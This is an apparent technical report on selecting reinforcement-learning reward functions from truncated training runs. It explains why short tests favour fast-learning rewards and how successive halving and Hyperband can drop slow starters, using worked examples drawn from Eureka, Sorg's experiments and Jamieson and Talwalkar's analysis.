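# Choosing reward functions from short training runs: the bias towards fast learners and what the saved compute buys

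## What does it cost to test a candidate reward function, and how is the test shortened?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that computes the rewards is called the reward function. Designers rarely know in advance which of several plausible reward functions will produce the best agent, so they train an agent on each candidate and keep the function that produced the best one. Language models can now write dozens of candidates with little effort, but testing each one takes as much compute as before. To save compute, designers often judge each candidate from a short training run. This can favour a reward function that helps the agent learn quickly over one that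 would have produced a better agent after full training.

One standard task is to make a simulated humanoid robot run as far as it can. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Eureka* to test an automated search for reward functions. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, is a neural network whose weights change during training. It takes in 108 numbers that describe the body and outputs 21 that drive the joints. One attempt at running is an episode. The designer cares about distance, so the task reward at each instant is the distance just gained, and the task return is the average total per episode.

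Training on the task reward alone often goes badly. An untrained robot falls over almost at once, and the few centimetres it gains carry little information about how to stay upright. Designers therefore add terms that pay for useful intermediate behaviour, a practice called reward shaping. For the robot, a shaped reward might be

f = distance gained + w × uprightness of the torso

where the weight w sets how much balance counts. Each value of w makes a different candidate reward, and so does each different way of measuring balance. The gain from shaping can be large. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, give scores for both kinds of training. On the humanoid, the task measure alone led to a score of 3.01 and the benchmark's hand-written shaped reward to 5.89. On a four-legged robot the two figures were 0.14 and 6.75.

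A learning curve plots task return against the amount of training on one candidate. Most curves rise and then flatten at a level called the plateau. Suppose the designer will finally train with the chosen reward for ten million simulator steps, which is called the full run. The robot reaches 5 metres after one million steps and 6 metres after ten million with candidate A, but 1 metre and then 15 with candidate B. B is a slow starter, meaning that it begins below its rival and ends above it. A designer who stops both runs at one million steps picks A and gives up 15 − 6 = 9 metres, which is the selection loss.

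### Two nested loops

A search for a reward function runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the policy acts in the simulator and the learning algorithm updates its weights using only the candidate reward f, for perhaps millions of steps. The outer loop compares the trained policies only on their task return J and keeps the f whose policy scored highest. Many systems then write new candidates modelled on the winner and repeat the process.

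Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave this problem its formal shape in 2009. With the amount of training written in, as Zhang, Hong and colleagues do in *ORSO* (2024), it reads roughly as follows:

find the f in R that maximises E[J(π_f)], where π_f = A(M, f, N)

R is the set of candidate rewards, M is the simulated environment, A is the learning algorithm, N is the number of training steps, and π_f is the resulting policy. E is the average over the randomness in training, since two runs on the same reward rarely produce the same policy. The formula depends on N, so cutting N changes the problem itself. In the example above, the correct answer changes from reward A at one million steps to reward B at ten million.

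Each candidate is scored by J rather than by the total of f that the agent collects, because an agent can collect a high total without doing the task. If w is large, a robot that stands still earns nearly the full reward for balance, and only the distance it covers shows that the reward function is useless. J can't be determined from a reward function's code, so scoring each candidate requires a training run.

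A full training run accurately measures how well a candidate does on J, the task reward the designer picked, but it can't correct a badly chosen J. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which re-implements 14 published search methods in one framework, reports that nine of 67 learned policies for simulated walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Human raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked on the spot earned comparable amounts.

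### What Eureka spent

Much of the later work on reward search with language models builds on Eureka, though automated reward search predates it. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the agent can observe. GPT-4 then wrote 16 candidate reward functions in Python. The system trained a policy on each one that ran without errors and added the best one to the prompt, with a summary of how the values of its terms changed during training. GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions for the next round. Each search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task.

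That makes at most 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs for one task, and at most 11,600 for the paper's 29 tasks. The actual numbers were lower because some candidates contained bugs and never trained.

Eureka trained a policy once for each candidate reward, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm) with the task's default parameters, and five times for the final reward. Zhang and colleagues describe this style of selection as training on every candidate to convergence. The visible compute saving during Eureka's search therefore came from running each candidate only once, rather than from shortening the runs.

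One search of up to 80 candidates took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so the five searches for each task took under 40 GPU-days. The searches were this fast because they used the Isaac Gym simulator, which speeds up policy learning by a factor of up to 1,000. Without that speed-up, a search that takes most of a day could take years.

Candidates vary so much in quality that saving compute by testing fewer of them is unsafe. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average candidate fails and that a designer needs several searches to find a good one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a re-run of Eureka on a task where a robot arm had to press a button. One round produced eight candidates, all valid code, and each was used to train a policy for one million steps.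 The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

### What later searches spend

Recent systems still train dozens or hundreds of policies per task. Gao and colleagues allowed 80 candidates per task on Isaac Gym, the same as a single Eureka search, and 512 per task on a harder benchmark of two-handed manipulation. They list the compute needed for repeated policy training as a limitation of their own method and of its rivals. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce the number of runs in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*. They report that their system averaged 39.5 runs per task on Isaac Gym, compared with 68.7 for Eureka. The averages were 57.8 and 80.1 on the two-handed benchmark, and 32.3 and 98.7 on ManiSkill2, another set of manipulation tasks.

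The newest comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, sets the amount of training per search in advance. Nearly every method gets eight candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, so one search trains 40 policies. Each policy trains for one million steps, or for 20 million on Assistax, a fast simulator of robots that assist patients. A search therefore takes 40 million steps in the ordinary case and 800 million on Assistax. Because chance affects every stage, a fair comparison also has to repeat the search. The paper runs it ten times per task on 15 of the tasks and five times on the other six, which means training 7,200 policies to evaluate one method.

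Changing how candidates are divided into rounds saves little compute. The same study tested 16 candidates on each of ten robot-arm tasks, in arrangements ranging from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The arrangement made no visible difference on seven tasks. On the other three, a single round without feedback did worst. For a designer who already uses a few rounds, the total compute is therefore mainly the number of candidates times the compute needed to test each one, and most of the effort to save compute has gone into reducing the amount each test needs.

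### Ways to shorten the test

A designer can shorten the test in five ways, each tied to a term in the formula above: train for fewer steps (a smaller N), run fewer random seeds (a rougher estimate of E), use a smaller policy network (a change in A), use a simpler simulator (a change in M), or replace J with a score that needs no training. Designers often combine these in a multi-fidelity evaluation, which tests all candidates with little compute and then retests only the survivors with more. This report focuses on the cut in training steps, but each of the other four shortcuts can also change the order of the candidates in its own way.

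Testing each candidate with fewer seeds shortens the test. A seed is the number that fixes the random events in a run, such as the network's initial weights. Gao and colleagues report a mean score of 5.89 for the humanoid's hand-written reward, with a standard deviation of 0.81 across five seeds. If each candidate gets only one run, two whose true averages differ by less than that standard deviation can easily be ranked in the wrong order. The top score among 16 single runs also tends to overstate how good that reward is, because the score is partly due to luck. More seeds reduce both problems, but each added seed takes as much compute as the first.

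*A smaller policy.* The gaps between candidates depend on the learner as well as on the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest learner on its robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. But if the network were too small to represent running, it would learn only to shuffle under every candidate, and the test would favour whichever reward taught shuffling best.

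A simpler simulator can shorten the test, but its coarse physics can make a bad gait look good, for instance if the feet slide where real feet would grip. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka for real robots, measures how much the physics matters by finding the range of each physical parameter over which a policy still succeeds. It then makes the final comparison of policies on the robot itself.

Scoring a reward without training takes the least compute of any test, and several systems do it to filter candidates before they train anything. CARD, a method by Sun and colleagues, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training run. This check can catch a reward that favours failed attempts, but it doesn't measure how well a policy will learn from a reward that ranks attempts correctly. The humanoid's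 plain task reward would pass, since it ranks attempts by distance, but it produced a far worse runner than the shaped reward did.

Yang and colleagues screen by a different signal, the consistency of the language model. They ask for many reward functions, count how often each component recurs, and treat those that appear in most samples as reliable. They also drop duplicate functions before any training. But rarity was a poor sign of low quality, so discarding unusual proposals would have lost some of the best material. The rarest components were often ones that human designers had never used, and agents trained without them did worse on a task with a simulated hand.

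One way to shorten the test is to train each candidate for fewer steps, which is called truncated evaluation. The designer sets the evaluation horizon, the amount of training after which a candidate gets its score, below the length of a full run. At a tenth of the full length, 400 runs use as much compute as 40 full runs. More elaborate methods also use short runs. Successive halving repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates and gives the rest more training, while ORSO divides training time among candidates as their scores come in. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies the same idea to the search for better search methods. It tries most variants with 24 to 30 policies per search instead of 40, and re-runs the last variant at the full budget.

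Whether truncation does harm depends on how closely the ranking of candidates at the short horizon matches their ranking after full runs. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (the same order). Zhang and colleagues warn that performance early in training may mislead. Repeating the short test with more seeds reduces seed noise, which is as likely to help one candidate as another, but it does not remove the short-horizon bias, which always favours fast learners. If A's robot reliably covers 5 metres after one million steps and B's reliably covers 1, A will rank first in all ten repeats of the short test.

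## Why would a reward function teach quickly but level off low?

A reward function affects both how fast an agent learns and what it finally learns to do. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes the aim of reward design as speeding up an agent's convergence to optimal behaviour, which covers both effects. A short training run mostly measures speed, so it is misleading when the features that make a reward easy to learn from also make the agent's performance level off lower.

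### Added terms that change the best behaviour

Suppose a maze has two exits, a near one that gives a task return of 0.6 and a far one that gives 1.0. An untrained agent rarely reaches either by chance, so the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for the near exit, hoping that once the agent has learned to get out, it will go on to find the far exit.

Under the shaped reward, the near exit is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the far exit is worth 1.0. The agent quickly learns to take the near exit, and its task return levels off at 0.6. More training doesn't help, because taking the near exit already maximizes the shaped reward. An agent trained without the bonus might score close to zero for a long time and then climb to 1.0. A designer who compares the two agents early in training picks the reward with the bonus, for a selection loss of 0.4. Any bonus above 0.4 produces the same plateau.

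*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a similar case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus on part of every lap, until they also penalised travel in the wrong direction.

A reward term can also help at one size and hurt at another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. The task return counted only the steps when the agent had just eaten. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst, but only a narrow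 range of penalties worked well, with the peak at 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it didn't eat often enough.

### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour alone

One family of added terms avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express a guess about how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

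F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer picks. They also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to terms that did not have this form.

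The maze shows why the theorem holds. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent gains each state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. The potentials of the states in between cancel, so the extra rewards on any path add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 in the room before the near exit, 0.3 and 0.4 in the two rooms on the way to the far exit, and zero at both exits.

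| Path | Extra rewards | Their sum | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near exit | +0.3, −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Far exit | +0.1, +0.1, −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

These potentials are a bad hint, since the first step towards the near exit earns 0.3 and the first step towards the far exit only 0.1. The far exit still gives 0.4 more in total, as it does on the task reward, because the agent loses the 0.5 when it leaves. This depends on the potential being zero at the exits. If the near exit also had a potential of 0.5, the agent would keep that amount, and the near path would earn 0.9 in total, compared with 0.8 for the far path.

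If every candidate consists of the task reward plus a term of this kind, the candidates in principle reach the same plateau and differ only in speed, so picking the fastest learner from a short run is sound. Many learning algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose Q-values start from the potentials. The potentials act as initial estimates, which the learner gradually replaces as it gains experience.

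Few candidates in a real search use potential-based shaping. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use it and mostly rely on hand-made terms that may change which policy is optimal. The balance term in the humanoid's reward, w × uprightness, is an example. It rewards a robot for standing still, whereas a potential-based version would reward only changes in uprightness. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to a designer who restricts the search to potential-based shaping, but not to one who asks a language model for whatever reward functions seem sensible.

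### Guidance that ends exploration

Even when the best behaviour stays the same, the agent may never find it. If the maze's bonus is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the near exit is worth 0.9 under the shaped reward, so the far exit is optimal again. But the bonus still draws the agent to the near exit early in training, and after that it mostly repeats what has worked.

Suppose the agent takes a random step one time in ten, choosing among four directions, and needs five particular steps in a row off its usual route to reach the far exit. The chance of that on each attempt is (0.1 × 0.25)⁵, or about one in 100 million, so the learning curve will stay flat at 0.6 for any practical amount of training. An agent without the bonus can get stuck in the same way, but it moves at random until it first reaches an exit, so it has a better chance of finding the far exit before it settles on a route. The potentials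 in the table carry the same risk, because they make the first step towards the near exit look three times as good as the first step towards the far one.

An agent that stops exploring can do worse than one that never learns. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. It always takes the action that its learned model of the world rates best. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The agent ate 408.7 with the best reward function in the search, which gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions it hadn't tried recently in that spot.

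Potential-based shaping could not have produced that last result, because its influence fades as the agent learns, and this agent needed a reason to keep exploring for its whole life. Sorg reports more generally that for some agents and environments, even the best potential-based reward is worse than one that is not potential-based. This happens, for example, with some agents that plan only a limited number of moves ahead.

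Neural networks weaken the guarantee in a different way. An agent with a separate table entry for every state can correct a bad first guess entry by entry, provided it keeps visiting all the states. A network uses the same weights for many states, so correcting its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. A shaping term changes the values the network has to fit, which changes the errors that remain when training stops. Two potential-based rewards with identical optimal policies can therefore lead to different plateaus, although the theorem still makes large differences less likely.

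A hint can also speed up learning without being a permanent part of the reward. Gupta and colleagues put it into an exploration bonus, which is extra value the agent assigns to actions it has seldom tried. The bonus is roughly divided by the square root of the number of tries, so after 10,000 tries it is about a hundredth of its original size. While the bonus is large, the hint steers the agent towards promising areas. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good hint can keep it from exploring the half without the goal. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for problems with a finite number of states, this speeds up learning and preserves the eventual performance, as long as the hint doesn't understate any state's true value by more than a fixed factor.

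### Rewards that suit one learner

A plateau depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, and the discount factor alone can change it. Many algorithms use a γ of 0.99, so a reward arriving 51 steps later counts for 0.99⁵¹, or just under 0.6, of its value. If the maze's far exit is 51 steps further away than the near one, the agent will prefer the near exit even with no bonus. Every potential-based reward will then plateau at 0.6 rather than 1.0. Sorg notes that designers often train agents on discounted rewards but judge them on undiscounted totals.

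Other settings can favour one candidate over another. Some algorithms add a small fixed bonus for acting unpredictably, to keep the agent exploring. If one candidate is another multiplied by 100, both have the same optimal policies, but the bonus is 100 times smaller relative to the larger rewards. The agent trained on the larger rewards may therefore stop exploring much sooner and level off lower.

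Comparisons between human-written and machine-written rewards have this problem too. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies using PPO with settings from the makers of Isaac Gym, and chose PPO because those settings work well with the hand-written rewards. A reward function written by a language model had to work with the same settings. If it levelled off low, it may have been a poor reward function, or it may only have needed a different learning rate.

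In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. The reward then works well with that set-up and poorly with others. They also found overfitting in a controlled study that imitated how expert practitioners usually design rewards.

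According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts usually try out rewards by hand until they find one that improves the task score and also lets the algorithm learn faster. Each trial uses a particular algorithm, settings and run length, so the winner is the reward that best fits them. A designer who tries many rewards on short runs will therefore tend to choose one that suits short runs, and that reward may lose its lead when the full run uses more steps or a different learning rate.

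Booth and colleagues found that the way experts assign numbers can also produce bad rewards. The experts tended to score each action by how good it is in a given situation compared with the alternatives. Learning algorithms maximise the total reward over time, so they can learn behaviour the expert didn't intend. In the grid with food and water, a designer might set 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for each step without thirst, because food matters more. Over 20 steps, an agent that stays at the water collects 20 × 0.5 = 10. An agent that walks back and forth might eat four times and be free of thirst for ten steps, collecting 4 + 5 = 9. The agent that maximises its reward therefore stays at the water and never eats.

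### How the best reward depends on the agent's lifetime

All of these causes involve some limit on the agent, such as the length of training. In Singh, Lewis and Barto's optimal reward framework, from which the search formula given earlier derives, the optimal reward depends on these limits. It is the candidate in R that maximises E[F(h)] rather than E[J(π_f)]. Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from the candidate in an environment drawn at random from some set, and F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the amount of food eaten. They chose the word "fitness" with evolution in mind. Animals find play and exploration rewarding, for example, though these help them reproduce only indirectly.

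If the candidate set R contains the task reward, the optimal reward does at least as well as the task reward by definition. Whether it does better depends on the agent. Singh and colleagues point out that a plain task-based reward would be enough given sufficient time, a stable environment and an algorithm guaranteed to converge. Their agents usually died before their learning converged, so learning speed mattered more than the eventual result.

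Sorg tested the effect of lifetime in an environment called Fish-or-Bait, a six-by-six grid with barriers, an endless supply of worms in one corner and an endless supply of fish in another. The agent can easily learn to eat worms where it finds them, for 0.04 points each. A fish is worth 1.0 point, as much as 25 worms, but fishing is hard to learn because the agent must first pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it.

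The agent used tabular Q-learning and took a random action one time in ten. Each candidate reward function consisted of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for all other times. Sorg searched for the best candidate separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000, and scored each candidate by the total points the agent earned over its life. His main results are averages over 200 runs.

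The best reward changed abruptly with lifetime. Up to 25,000 steps, nearly all the points came from worms. From 26,000 steps on, nearly all came from fish. The numbers in the best reward followed the same pattern:

- For lifetimes up to about 12,000 steps, too short to learn fishing, the best reward gave a little for worms and nothing for fish.
- Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps the agent could learn to fish but would not have time to profit from it. The best reward paid highly for worms and heavily penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's own preference.
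- From 26,000 steps on, the best reward paid highly for fish and heavily penalised worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait.

Sorg also tested the task reward with the best constant added for each lifetime. With that reward, fishing became worthwhile only in lifetimes of about 40,000 steps or more, and in those the agent earned roughly 450 points less than with the best reward. This threshold also depended on the agent. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, it ate its bait by accident more often, and fishing needed a longer lifetime to be worthwhile.

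Sorg scored each reward by everything the agent earned during its life, including the poor returns while it was still learning. A designer who will deploy only the finished policy doesn't care about those early returns, and most reward searches score only how well the current policy performs. When the two rewards from either side of the switch were compared directly, the fishing agent took about 12,000 steps to learn, then earned points faster than the worm-eating agent and had caught up on total points by step 26,000. Scored on current performance, fishing would take the lead soon after step 12,000. The right evaluation horizon therefore depends on whether the agent's performance during training matters.

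On either score, the worm reward is the right choice for a designer who tests and trains for 10,000 steps, but a mistake if the full run lasts 50,000 steps. Whether a short test causes short-horizon bias therefore depends on how long the designer intends the full run to be. Designers may extend training after a search, which can turn a good choice into a bad one.

A short test can also fail to separate the candidates at all. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward in that version made opening boxes more attractive than wandering around hungry, so the agent had already learned to open them when food appeared at step 10,000. An agent with the best purely food-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. The search covered 54,000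 reward functions, and all of them would have scored zero in any test of that version shorter than 10,000 steps.

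## How does successive halving drop candidates, and when does it drop the best one?

Successive halving, which drops the worse half of the candidates after each round of training, needs far less compute than a full run for every candidate, but it loses the best one if that candidate is in the worse half at any of the cuts. A simple model of a learning curve shows when this happens:

J(t) = A × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

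Here t is the amount of training as a percentage of a full run, A is the plateau, and τ sets how slowly the curve approaches it. The curve starts at zero and covers 63% of the distance to its plateau by t = τ and 95% by t = 3τ. Real learning curves are much rougher, but smooth ones are enough to show the problem.

Compare a fast reward (A = 0.6, τ = 10) with a slow starter (A = 1.0, τ = 50):

| Training, % of a full run | 12.5 | 25 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
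|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reward | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slow starter | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The curves cross at about t = 45. A designer who compares them before then picks the fast reward, which gives a selection loss of 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26. The slow starter is still improving at t = 100, so the loss would grow towards 0.40 if training continued past that point.

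Each curve starts out close to a straight line with slope A/τ, so a very short test ranks candidates by A/τ, which is 0.06 for the fast reward and 0.02 for the slow starter. A very long test ranks them by A alone. How long the better candidate stays behind depends mostly on the difference in speed. If the slow starter had τ = 20 instead of 50, the curves would cross at about t = 8, and a test at a tenth of a full run would already pick the better candidate.

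### Why more seeds don't help

Extra seeds reduce the random error in the scores but not the short test's bias towards fast learners. Suppose single runs scatter around the curves with a standard deviation of 0.15. At t = 12.5 the fast reward leads by 0.21 on average. With one run each, the slow starter scores higher by chance about one time in six. With ten runs each, its average score is higher only about one time in a thousand, so the designer almost always makes the wrong choice.

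At t = 100 the slow starter now leads by 0.26 on average, so the same seeds are useful. Going from one run to ten cuts the chance of a wrong choice from about one in ten to less than one in ten thousand.

The kind of error a reduced test adds depends on how it was reduced. *HPOBench* (Eggensperger, Müller and colleagues, 2021) collects more than 100 test problems for hyperparameter search, each with versions that take less compute than the full test. For Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, these versions use fewer repetitions, so the scores are noisier but not biased towards any candidate. For most of the neural-network problems, they stop training earlier, which can favour fast learners no matter how often the test is repeated.

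### Eight candidates and three cuts

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took successive halving from the literature on bandit problems, in which someone has to divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality. Applied to reward functions, a common version works like this:

1. Choose a set of candidates and a length for the first run.
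2. Train an agent on each candidate for that length and measure its task return.
3. Drop the worse half of the candidates.
4. Double the training length, continue the surviving runs up to it, and measure again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one candidate is left, and finish its run.

Suppose a designer has eight candidates. One is the slow starter from the table. The other seven are fast, with τ = 10 and plateaus evenly spaced from 0.40 to 0.60. The designer measures task return at t = 12.5, 25, 50 and 100.

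| Trained to | Candidates | Added compute, in full runs | Plateaus of those that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.60 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.57, 0.60 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | – |

In the first round the slow starter scores 0.22, and the fast candidates score between 0.29 and 0.43. It comes last and drops out, and the best fast candidate goes on to win. The search takes 2.5 full runs instead of 8, with a selection loss of about 0.26. (The figure of 2.5 assumes that the designer saves each agent and resumes its training. If every round starts from scratch, the total is 4.)

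Dividing the same 2.5 full runs equally among the candidates would also miss the slow starter if the designer picked the leader, because every candidate would train to t = 31, where the slow starter is fifth of eight. Halving is a little more forgiving, because a candidate only has to be in the better half to survive. The slow starter enters the top four at about t = 33, well before it takes the lead at t = 45. With rounds ending at t = 33, 66 and 100, halving would find it using about 4.6 full runs, but a designer would need to know the curves to choose those horizons. Harsher cuts reduce halving's advantage. If the designer kept only the best quarter, the first cut would have to wait until t = 41 for the slow starter to survive.

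Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) note in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that successive halving depends on a high correlation between the rankings at different training lengths. In the example, the rank correlation between t = 12.5 and t = 100 is only 0.33, even though the short test puts the seven fast candidates in the right order. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice either, because it measures agreement across all the candidates and the designer needs only the best one. With 79 fast candidates and one slow starter that moves from last place to first, the rank correlation is 0.93, but the selection loss is still 0.26.

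A version of the method for many machines, asynchronous successive halving (ASHA), has also spread. In ordinary successive halving, every run in a round has to finish before any survivor can continue, so machines stand idle. ASHA promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks in the top share of the runs that have reached the same length. Franceschi and colleagues say this often makes the search much faster in practice. It doesn't help the slow starter, because ASHA still compares candidates at t = 12.5, where the slow starter is behind every fast candidate, whatever order they finish in.

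### When every early score is zero

Some task rewards are given only for complete success, for example 1 if a robot leaves a drawer open and 0 otherwise. With a reward this sparse, all the agents may still score zero at the first cut, and the choice of survivors is then arbitrary. With eight candidates, the best one survives such a cut with probability 1/2. If all the remaining candidates also tie at the second and third cuts, its chance falls to 1/4 and then 1/8, the same as if one of the eight had been picked at random at the start.

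How successive halving handles ties depends on the implementation. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) keeps the top k candidates and gives no rule for ties, so a program that sorts a list may keep whichever tied candidates come first. Read literally, the pseudocode by Jamieson and Talwalkar keeps every candidate that ties with the last one to qualify. This protects the best candidate but saves no compute while all scores are zero.

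More testing can help if the policies that scored zero have slightly different success rates. A policy that opens the drawer in one attempt out of 200 will score zero in about 90% of tests with 20 attempts, but in fewer than 1% of tests with 1,000. If no policy has learned to open the drawer, more attempts won't separate the candidates. The designer then has to train for longer or measure something finer, such as how far the drawer moved. A finer measure relies on a guess about what progress looks like, so it can favour the wrong candidate too.

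### What the guarantee requires

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best candidate if its budget is large enough. They state their results for losses, where lower is better, but the same argument works for task return. The proof uses an envelope, which is a bound on how far a curve can still be from its limit after t units of training. In the example, the distance from the limit is exp(−t/50) for the slow starter and 0.6 × exp(−t/10) for the best fast reward.

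Two candidates are certain to be in their final order once each score differs from its limit by less than half the gap between the two limits. The limits here are 1.0 and 0.6, so each score must be within 0.2 of its limit, which puts the slow starter above 0.8 and the fast reward below 0.8. The fast reward meets this condition at t = 11, but the slow starter doesn't meet it until t = 50 × ln 5, about 80% of a full run, when exp(−t/50) falls below 0.2. Li and colleagues also analyse a version with a fixed maximum run, where the limit is the score at the end of that run. The gap is then 0.26, and the condition holds from about t = 66.

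The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The curves are in the right order from t = 45, and halving keeps the slow starter if the cut comes at t = 33 or later. The condition is stricter than necessary because the envelope bounds how far a score is from its limit but not whether the score is above or below it. At t = 45 the slow starter scores 0.59 and its envelope is 0.41, so the theory allows a limit anywhere from about 0.19 to 1.00. A designer who knows that these curves only rise could rule out the lower half of that range.

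Jamieson and Talwalkar show that if all candidates get equal training, any budget below the one their condition implies would lead to the wrong choice for some set of curves with the same limits.

For successive halving, the sufficient budget in their theorem is

z = 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × the largest value of i × (1 + tᵢ), for i from 2 to n

where n is the number of candidates, numbered from best to worst by their limits, and tᵢ is the training needed before the widest envelope falls below half the gap between candidate i and the best. The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For the eight candidates above, z comes to about 29 full runs, more than three times the compute needed to train all eight to the end. The theorem is therefore no use for a search this small.

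Successive halving becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's examples, with evenly spaced limits, it needs a budget proportional to about 4n log₂ n, while equal allocation needs at least n² in the worst case. The two budgets are equal at 16 candidates. At 80 candidates, the size of one Eureka search, successive halving needs about a third as much as equal allocation.

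In practice nobody knows the envelopes. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that, without some assumption about how fast the curves converge, no algorithm can rule out a candidate with certainty or confirm that it has found the best one, because a curve may still rise however long it has been flat. They also give a fall-back bound on the selection loss, which shrinks as the budget grows. For eight candidates and a budget of 2.5 full runs, the bound is 4.9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

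Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021) write in *DEHB* that successive halving may miss the best configuration even with infinite resources. This is compatible with the theorem because they describe the version that most people use, in which the first run has a fixed length. Repeating that version forever would drop the slow starter at t = 12.5 every time. Jamieson and Talwalkar instead split the budget equally among the rounds, so a larger budget makes every round longer, including the first. The equal split avoids the problem, but in the example its first round reaches t = 33 only when the whole budget is about 7.9 full runs, almost enough to train all eight candidates to the end.

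### Hyperband: several schedules at once

A designer with eight fixed candidates can protect the slow starter by making the first run long enough. Starting at t = 25 raises the total from 2.5 to 4 full runs but still drops the slow starter, which ranks seventh of eight at that point. Starting at t = 50 takes 6 full runs and keeps it, because it leads by then. This saves a quarter of the compute of eight full runs, whereas the original schedule saves more than two-thirds.

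The designer can't tell how many candidates to start with before seeing the learning curves. Li and colleagues call this the "n versus B/n" problem, because a budget B spread over n candidates gives each an average of B/n, so the designer has to choose between many short tests and a few long ones. Many short tests are better when candidates differ a lot and the differences show early, while a few long tests are better when curves converge slowly or finish close together.

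Hyperband, the method that Li and colleagues propose, avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different first horizons. Each of these schedules is called a bracket. The designer sets the maximum run R and the factor η by which each cut reduces the field, and a formula fixes the rest. With η = 2 and a shortest run of an eighth of R, it gives four brackets, and the most aggressive one is exactly the schedule that dropped the slow starter:

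| Bracket | At t = 12.5 | At 25 | At 50 | At 100 | Compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second | – | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Third | – | – | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| No early stopping | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |

Running all the brackets tests 22 candidates and uses as much compute as 12.25 full runs. Hyperband draws new candidates for each bracket instead of reusing the same eight, which suits a reward search where a language model can easily write more.

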